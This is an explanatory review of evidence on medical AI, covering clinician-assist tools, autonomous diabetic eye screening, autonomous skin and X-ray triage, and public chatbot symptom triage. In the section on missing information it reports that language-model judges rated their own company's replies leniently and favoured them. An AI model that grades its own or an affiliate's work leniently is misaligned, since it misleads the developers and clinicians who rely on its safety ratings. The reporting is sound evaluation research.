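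In 2025, Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o and added to the clinics' electronic record. The clinician sees the patient and enters findings and decisions as usual. The tool then checks the entries in the background and interrupts only if it finds a possible mistake, and the clinician decides whether to change anything. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the clinicians were treating real patients. But the reviewers judged the care from the notes, which the tool may also have improved, and the study did not show a clear benefit for patients' health.

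In the Penda design, the computer monitors the person, which is close to what Casner wanted for pilots. The same formula applies with the roles exchanged: e is the clinician's error rate, c is the share of those errors that the AI's warnings fix, and h is the share of correct decisions that the warnings spoil. If clinicians are wrong in 20% of visits and the warnings fix only 15% of those errors while spoiling 1% of the correct decisions, the error rate falls to 17.8%. The AI fixes a much smaller share of errors than the physician in the table above, who fixed half, but it still helps because there are more errors to find. A second check is most useful when it reviews the work of whoever makes more mistakes, and on written cases that is increasingly the human.

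### Whether the doctor now makes the answer worse

One can argue from this evidence that physicians have begun to reduce accuracy. MAI-DxO was right more than twice as often as physicians with references, and physicians using GPT-5.4 scored below leading models working alone. As e falls, the formula requires that reviewers almost never override a correct answer, and Wu and colleagues' study gives no evidence that physicians are so restrained. Wu and colleagues do not propose removing the doctor, but they expect health systems to move from reviewing every output to auditing the AI systems, because reviewing each case "is neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable". They also ask what care the patient would otherwise get. If the patient would wait months for a specialist, the comparison should include the harm of delay.

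Another language model, rather than a physician, can review a model's answers. Wu and colleagues had language models review each other's NOHARM answers and found that this could reduce potential harm. Models from different companies worked better together than one model reviewing itself, presumably because they made different mistakes. But as with human reviewers, adding AI reviewers did not always help. The gains depended on a strong model giving the final answer, and a poorly chosen team could do worse than its best member alone.

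The usual objection is that the tests leave out most of the doctor's job. Carvalho and colleagues argue that the headline results come from artificial conditions that lack the complexity of real practice. This criticism is largely justified, because in all of these case tests someone had already decided which facts belonged in the file. Physicians do much of their work before that point, when they notice that a patient is greyer than last week or that the story doesn't match the bruises. The comparison therefore excludes one of physicians' main advantages.

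Still, this reply is a stronger argument for needing doctors to gather information than for needing them to judge it. If a nurse or physician examines the patient and records the findings, a model could in principle do the rest, just as a cardiologist can read a heart scan that a nurse recorded. The reply holds fully only where the finding and its meaning are hard to separate, or where the examiner must already suspect something to know where to look. That is probably common, but nobody has measured how common. Studies designed like Lopez and colleagues' also suggest that whatever the examiner suspects will end up in the notes and influence the model.

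Accountability is a separate reason to keep physicians involved. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system around the principle that a licensed professional should be accountable for decisions about a patient, as many laws and professional rules require. An accountable physician has a personal reason to be careful, and the patient has someone to question and blame. Accuracy scores don't measure these benefits. But accountability makes patients safer only if the physician catches errors. Developers currently expect physicians to take responsibility for every output of systems whose worst errors are omissions, and a physician who signs 200 AI-written plans a day may not improve any of them.

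The two sides could settle part of this with data that are not especially hard to collect. A clinic using AI drafts would need to keep each draft, record what the physician changed, and have independent experts judge both versions once the patient's diagnosis was clear. That would give c and h for real physicians with real patients, and show whether the errors they fix are worse than the ones they add. It would also have to be repeated as the AI improved. (The result would apply to physicians only. Laypeople using the same models are in a different position, since they have less knowledge with which to catch an error.)

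In its next study, Microsoft plans to have emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. These will be real patients, without a gatekeeper who knows the whole file. Comparing the two assessments should show how often they differ and, with follow-up, which was right, but not how physicians would have used MAI-DxO's answer if they had seen it first.

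## Eye screening for diabetes without an eye specialist

Many people with diabetes have nobody to examine their eyes, so without an AI system they may not be screened at all. In the studies of language models, by contrast, a physician would have seen the patient with or without the AI. Eye screening is therefore one of the strongest cases for an autonomous system, and one of the few with several years of results.

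### Why people go unscreened

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge, bleed and leak, and in the most advanced stage, called proliferative retinopathy, fragile new ones grow. In a complication called diabetic macular oedema, fluid swells the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. People often notice nothing until the damage is advanced. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. Laser treatment and drugs lower the risk.

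Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The examination usually requires a separate visit to an eye specialist, and *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* lists cost, logistics and the lack of a local specialist among the reasons patients miss it. A clinic can instead photograph the retina and send the pictures to a specialist. More people then get screened, but someone still has to read every picture, and the patient has to wait for the result.

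### How IDx-DR reaches a result

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the centre of the macula. The operators in the trial behind the authorisation had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. An image-quality algorithm then checks whether the right part of the retina is in view and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try up to three more times.

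Once the photographs pass, separate detectors look for the typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their output into one result for the patient. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional if the software detects more than mild retinopathy, and otherwise rescreen the patient in 12 months.

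Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, sets out the conditions of use. The system is for adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it works with only one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The maker must provide a training programme. If the software gives no result, the clinic should immediately retest or refer the patient, because they may have sight-threatening disease.

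These rules keep the setting controlled, much as a defibrillator's own pads do. When different operators repeatedly photographed 24 people using several cameras of the approved type, the results agreed 99.6% of the time. However, a cataract (a clouded lens) or a small pupil can spoil even a photograph that a trained operator has taken correctly.

### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites in 2017. After the clinic's own staff had used IDx-DR, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Expert readers at a separate centre graded these without seeing the AI's result. For the 852 patients whose images they could grade, the results were as follows:

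| IDx-DR result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| No result (poor images) | 10 | 23 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above the targets agreed with the FDA. The software gave a result for 96.1% of patients. Nearly a quarter of all patients needed eye drops first.

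Of the 581 people whom IDx-DR would have told to return in a year, 25 (about 4%) had disease that needed a specialist. Most of these missed cases were not urgent. The system flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling that appeared only on retinal scans, the system had caught 47 of 51 patients with sight-threatening disease. Slower disease can still be caught at the next screening if the patient comes back.

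An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Part of the drop came from a stricter test, since the professional photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught only 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard. That comparison is rough because the patients were different. IDx, Abràmoff's own company, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company.

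IDx-DR checks for fewer conditions than an eye specialist would. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system referred only five of them, in each case for retinopathy. The FDA's summary warns that the system does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes still need a separate check. Patients who have just received a negative result may not understand why they need another check.

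### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google began to test its eye-screening software there. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was over 90% accurate in earlier tests and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

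Researchers from Google visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the screening software. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. The software also ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections delayed screening. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

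The study's original rules required a patient with a rejected image to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. A patient without a car or paid leave could lose a day's wages because an image was too dark. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it.

According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records, and only patients who needed to travel had to. This deferral saved patients some journeys but took up the time of eye specialists, who were in short supply in Thailand.

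When the system worked, nurses could tell patients about a positive result immediately. Beede describes one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own as "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared more about how the visit went than about whether a machine or a person had read their images.

### Accuracy in Thailand and India

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured the system's accuracy in a larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the Thai national screening programme. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for local retina specialists. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the specialists.

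The specialists in this study also checked every image, so patients never depended on the software alone. But a reviewer can be less accurate than the software. If the specialists' readings had replaced the software's, about 15 of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease would have gone undetected, compared with about nine if the software had decided. Referring patients when either the specialist or the software found disease would miss fewer cases than relying on one alone, but it would also send more healthy people to specialists. Clinics already referred 31.5% of patients, for retinopathy, poor images or weak eyesight.

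Even an accurate result can protect a patient's sight only if someone acts on it. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the study did not establish whether faster results would make more patients attend their referrals, or whether the health system could treat them if they did.

Brant and colleagues checked the same system in India after it had screened more than 600,000 people. They compared its results with those of American ophthalmologists on 4,537 images, one per patient, from 45 sites. The system graded four of the 146 cases of severe or proliferative retinopathy as only moderate, but all 146 patients still qualified for referral, because patients with moderate disease or an ungradable image are also referred. In the wider group with sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema, 3.7% of patients did not qualify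 for referral.

This is one of the few published checks on a medical AI years after its introduction, and the result is reassuring. The software missed none of the 146 cases of severe disease, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be around 2%. The researchers, many of them from Google and its sister company Verily, included only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have excluded some of the hardest. The software also worked alone at only some of the sites. Ophthalmologists fully examined the hospital patients and remotely reviewed cases from the rural vision centres.

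### What happens to a patient with a bad photograph

Rejecting poor images protects the software's accuracy because it avoids guesses that could be wrong and usually excludes those cases from the calculation of sensitivity and specificity. The effect on the patient depends on what the clinic does next. Of the 208 patients with more than mild retinopathy in the 2018 trial, IDx-DR flagged 173 and rejected the images of ten. If the clinics referred those ten as well, 88% of the patients with disease would get a referral, compared with 83% if the ten went home with no result and no appointment.

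The share of rejected images varies widely between settings:

| System and setting | Conditions | No usable result |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, American trial | One camera model, retakes, eye drops if needed | 4% of patients |
| Google, Thai clinics | Busy clinics, often in poor light | More than 20% of images |
| Google, Indian sites | Three camera models, retakes, eye drops if needed | 21% of images |
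| IDx-DR, German hospital | Two camera models, no retakes after rejection, no eye drops | 37% of patients |

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports the German results, which come from 875 patients admitted to a diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs from 92 patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228. The researchers ruled out eye drops because the drops can, in rare cases, trigger a dangerous rise in eye pressure, and they barred retakes to imitate a busy clinic. They acknowledge that retakes would have produced more results. The patients also differed from those in the American trial, so the change in procedure may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that the 96% figure is a poor guide for a clinic that skips eye drops and retakes.

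Practice also affected image quality. One photographer, a medical student, saw their share of unusable images fall from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth. After a break of more than six months during the pandemic, it rose to 19%. Staff at a clinic that screens only a few patients a month might never get enough practice to bring their share down.

The software was less likely to give a result for older patients and those with narrow pupils. Among people with a pupil narrower than 3 millimetres, it could give a result for only 32%. Patients with a result had a mean age of 46, compared with over 60 for those without one. Of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of images. In India, the software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Excluding these cases from an accuracy figure can make a system look better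 at finding disease than it is, because some of the people most likely to have the disease are left out.

Human review of rejected images helps only if a human can read them. In India, ophthalmologists considered 13.1% of images ungradable, while the software rejected 20.9%, so they could have read several hundred of the images it rejected. In Germany, ophthalmologists could read only about one in six of the image sets that IDx-DR rejected. Most of those patients needed a better photograph or an examination in person.

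Among the German patients who got a result, IDx-DR overestimated the severity of the disease in 41% and underestimated it in 4.8%, including two patients with severe retinopathy. The European version reports four grades of severity, so many of these errors were off by one grade. Hunfeld and colleagues concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system, largely because of the false positives.

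### Does it get more people to a specialist?

The best evidence on access comes from *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial among 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. The researchers offered half of them an IDx-DR examination during a routine visit to their diabetes clinic. The others received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group.

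The gap is that large partly because of the study's design: one group was examined on the spot, while the other had to make another appointment. Avoiding that extra appointment is also how the system is supposed to help. The participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allows, and their pupils were wide enough for good photographs without drops, which is less likely in older people.

The AI flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 saw an eye care provider within six months. The other nine did not, although they had just heard that they had signs of eye disease. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the images, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%. Those figures imply that about ten of the 25 had the disease and 15 were false alarms. A false alarm causes a family some worry and an unnecessary trip, and it uses up an appointment with a specialist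 who may have few available.

The trial cannot separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of having a camera in the clinic, because it had no group whose photographs went to a human reader. Wolf and colleagues recommend that comparison for future work. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that comes closer to it. Researchers screened 827 people and randomly assigned the 275 who needed a referral to hear so immediately from the AI or later, after a human had graded the images. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended their referral, against 39.6% in the other. The faster result that autonomous AI allows therefore brought in about 12 more people per 100, a useful gain but much smaller than the one in the American trial.

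A rough calculation shows when the benefits of autonomous screening outweigh its errors. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy that needs a specialist, and all of them have the AI examination. At the sensitivity found in the 2018 trial, it would flag 87. If 64% of those then attended, as in the trial among young people, 56 would reach a specialist. With an ordinary referral, 22 would do so at the rate in that trial's control group, and just under 50 at the rate for American adults. The benefit therefore shrinks as attendance at ordinary referrals rises. Where more than 56% already attend, replacing the specialist's examination with the AI could leave more disease untreated.

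The calculation assumes that the software gives everyone a result. If 37% got none, as in Germany, and only 22% of those saw a specialist, the total number seeing one would fall from 56 to about 43. Image rejection can cancel much of the gain in access unless the clinic widens the pupils, retakes the photographs or makes sure that patients whose images are rejected get an appointment.

Some people who would have seen a specialist may also choose an AI examination instead. In a survey after the trial, 85% of the AI group said they were likely to choose an AI examination next time, and 57% said they were likely to choose a visit to an eye care provider. People who had been seeing a provider regularly could lose their glaucoma check if they switched.

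Autonomous screening has spread unevenly. Google Research reports that its system has provided over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia. Brant and colleagues cite a US database covering 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for autonomous screening from 2019 to 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The company also agrees by contract to accept liability for the system's diagnoses, an arrangement the review calls exceptional.

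### Other devices that diagnose without an expert

Several other eye systems now work the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* describes two that are available in the United States. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88% in a trial of 942 people. AEYE-DS, which works with a handheld camera, had a sensitivity of 92 to 93% in its trials and gave a result for more than 99% of patients. That last figure is notable because handheld cameras have reduced the share of usable images by about 20% when the operator does not widen the pupils, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*.

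Good results for one product are weak evidence that another will perform well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several systems in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. The system with the best overall accuracy missed nearly a third of the patients who needed a referral.

In Britain, Skin Analytics' DERM system assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whose family doctors suspect cancer. It can clear a harmless-looking lesion without a dermatologist reviewing the image. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin. Its misses are hard to count because patients it clears usually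 have no biopsy, so a missed melanoma is discovered only if the patient returns or someone checks later cancer records.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, signs off chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European approval in 2022. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It correctly left 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for radiologists, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and would have signed off 120 of the 429 normal ones. Of the 130 X-rays it would have signed off in total, ten (about one in 13) were abnormal, one of them critically. This error rate is much higher than the sensitivity suggests because most patients in the study had abnormal X-rays. The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays,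 though radiologists may leave out minor findings they consider irrelevant to the patient's care.

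## Chatbots that tell the public how urgent their symptoms are

In eye screening, clinic staff take the photographs and the software rejects any that are too poor to read. Someone at home who asks a chatbot whether a headache can wait until Monday has no such help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. These people decide for themselves what their symptoms mean, with advice from the AI, and usually no clinician sees the conversation.

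One of the test cases in that study shows how much the user has to do alone. A 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. If it came on suddenly, he may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care. He has to tell the chatbot that it was sudden, though he may not realise this matters. He then has to understand a reply that may list several possible causes, some of them harmless. Finally, he has to decide whether to go to hospital on the chatbot's advice. A mistake at any of these steps can keep him from getting the right care, even if the chatbot is able to give the correct answer.

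### The Oxford study

Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested whether people assess symptoms better with a chatbot than without one. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones and the student's headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website.

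When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

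The 94.9% figure probably overstates the models' accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is much smaller. However, the models chose the wrong level of care in more than 40% of cases even when they had all the facts, so perfect communication with users would not have made them good at triage.

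### Where the information was lost

The conversations show that accuracy dropped at two points. Given the full scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition. In conversation with a participant, they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, because participants left out details or the model misread what they wrote. Participants then named a relevant condition in about a third of cases, a drop at least as large as the first.

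Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people described the student's headache in similar words, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that it came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as an inconsistency in the model. The mention of sudden onset may explain the difference, although a severe headache with a stiff neck should have been enough of a warning.

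Missing facts are less likely to explain the loss after the chatbot answered. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few corrected the model after it misunderstood them, so laypeople can catch some errors.

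This supports the claim that laypeople miss errors in AI output, but it doesn't show that experts would have caught them, because no doctors did the same task. In other studies, physicians too discarded good suggestions from language models. Participants also had to imagine their symptoms. A real patient can answer a follow-up question without checking a script, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type much.

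### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

All three models in the Oxford study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone wouldn't help a user who leaves out the important symptom. Doctors ask questions to find out what a patient hasn't mentioned, and a chatbot can do the same.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people who described their symptoms in the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. In one version, users led the conversation, as they do with most chatbots. In the other four, the chatbot interviewed them before giving a diagnosis, using either a standard list of medical questions or its own. An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average in the four interviewing versions, with no clear difference between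 the standard questions and the chatbot's own. The chatbot's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of physicians who read the same conversations but couldn't ask any questions themselves.

The participants had real symptoms, and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The result suggests that a better interview can recover much of what users leave out. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers could check accuracy only for people who reported a diagnosis from a health care provider. Those figures would miss anyone who never saw a doctor after a reassuring answer. Breda and colleagues also measured whether the chatbot reached the right diagnosis, but not whether users understood it or went to the right place for care. Problems at those steps hurt the Oxford participants' results at least as much as leaving out information did.

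A later trial on the Google Health app, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), asked users what they gained from the conversation. It offered 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Those with the specialised chatbot more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians gave both kinds similarly high safety ratings. But the trial did not compare them with having no chatbot, and its users were preparing to see a doctor, not deciding whether they needed to see one.

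### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, but also says it can recommend "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

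They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the message contained a remark that could bias the answer, such as false reassurance. This gave 960 messages. Each one told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided, to ask no questions and to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct level using published guidelines. For half the scenarios, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer:

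| Correct level | Scenarios | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot's under-triage of more than half of the emergencies made headlines, as did its over-triage of patients who could have stayed at home. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that it told 64.8% of the latter group to seek immediate care, but that figure includes anyone it told to see a doctor at all, even within a few weeks.

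The emergency figure comes from only two conditions: an asthma attack in a patient who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognised warning signs and then explained them away. With ketoacidosis, it told all the patients to go to hospital when it had only their symptoms, but underestimated the urgency of 5 of 16 cases when it also had test results, some of which looked reassuring.

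After peer reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four classic ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 33 of 192, or 17%. That figure is no better as an estimate of the overall miss rate, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose. The chatbot recognised the dramatic emergencies but missed some that were still developing. People are also more likely to ask a chatbot about developing emergencies, since someone whose face has dropped on one side may call an ambulance instead.

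The results for suicide warnings were more worrying. ChatGPT Health can display a notice that directs the user to crisis services. In seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the notice appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and whether it appeared did not consistently depend on how much danger the patient was in. For one high-risk patient, the notice appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when the message also included laboratory results, which a doctor would not regard as a reason to worry less.

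One reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations of each scenario rarely changed the answer, so the 960 responses were effectively far fewer separate tests. Reviewers also objected that real patients don't write such tidy messages or demand a one-letter answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that clear and complete messages should make the task easier, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real patients.

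### How much depends on the form of the answer

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 descriptions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the results were:

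| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Ordinary text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |

When the models answered in ordinary text, every error was advice classed as 24-to-48-hour care, though the models usually told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The four-level scale has no category for "today", so this advice counted as under-triage. A physician on the research team judged such advice safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at all.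 That is one physician's view against that of the three who set the original answers, but it leaves the most important case in doubt.

The answer format can also distort results in the opposite direction. In an asthma case written by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its ordinary answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people with emergencies get bad advice from chatbots. The re-test doesn't show that the advice is safe either, because the models tended to under-triage the asthma patient in every format when they were given only the symptoms.

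Calling conditional advice safe is also a problem, because such advice leaves part of the medical judgement to the person who asked for help. About 60% of the ordinary answers made the next step depend on something the user had to check or report. A clinician would regard "go in if your ketones are moderate or high" as a sensible plan, but a layperson has to find a test kit, read the result correctly and then act on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. That would test the model's side of a longer conversation, but the Oxford results suggest that real users would still do worse.

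A larger test of 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases found fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented cases, each described in one long message with all the relevant facts. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. All their other errors overstated the urgency, and they were right about only a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. The chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 missed emergencies, so a user could not have detected the mistakes from the stated confidence.

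Newer models are not reliably better at this task. Weilnhammer and colleagues made four comparisons between older and newer chatbots from the same families, and the newer one was more accurate in two and slightly less accurate in the other two. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Those models are now old, but the results are a reason to test each new model rather than assume it is better.

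### Why exam scores overstate safety

These results seem surprising given the models' near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *MTDiag* (2026) cites a review of 39 medical tests for language models, in which accuracy reached 90% on knowledge questions but fell to about 45% on diagnostic tasks closer to practice. An expert writing an exam question selects the relevant facts and makes sure that one of the options is correct, but a chatbot user does neither. In the Oxford study, models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions, while participants who used the models got fewer than 20% of the matching scenarios right.

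Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. A simulated patient has the script in its prompt and tends to use it, so these simulations, though cheap, are a poor way to predict what real users will leave out.

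In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested how four recent models replied. A safe reply would point out the gap, ask a question or make clear that the answer was uncertain. The models, which had all scored between 92% and 96% on exam questions, sometimes gave a confident answer instead. Afrasyab also removed the patient description from multiple-choice questions and added the option "not enough information", but the models still chose a diagnosis or treatment 10% to 20% of the time.

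The share of conversational replies rated as overconfident depended on which model marked them. Unlike exam answers, free-text replies can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether they are cautious enough. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident. Models from three other companies rated 30% of the same replies as overconfident, and their marking moved GPT-5.5 from second place to third. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 marked every model leniently, but all four models also tended to favour their own company's replies.

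Clinicians were stricter than the AI judges. On a sample of 50 replies from the four models, GPT-5.5 judged 16% inappropriate, while two independent clinicians judged 30% and 48% inappropriate. A developer that uses its own model as the judge could therefore report that a system is much safer than a clinician would consider it. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was small and the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies. The deletions were also crude. In an audit of 33 of the shortened messages, 24 broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered properly. But the gap between the AI judges and the clinicians was wider for the messages that did lack important medical information.

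### Compared with no doctor, or with a search engine

The main argument for these chatbots is that many people who use them have no better option. Rowe, in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, cites a survey in which one in seven people in Britain had turned to a chatbot instead of seeing their family doctor, a quarter of them because of waiting times. Rowe points out that primary care doctors make diagnostic errors too, at an estimated rate of 10 to 15%, and that delayed care also kills people. On this view, warning people off chatbots mostly leaves them with worse guidance.

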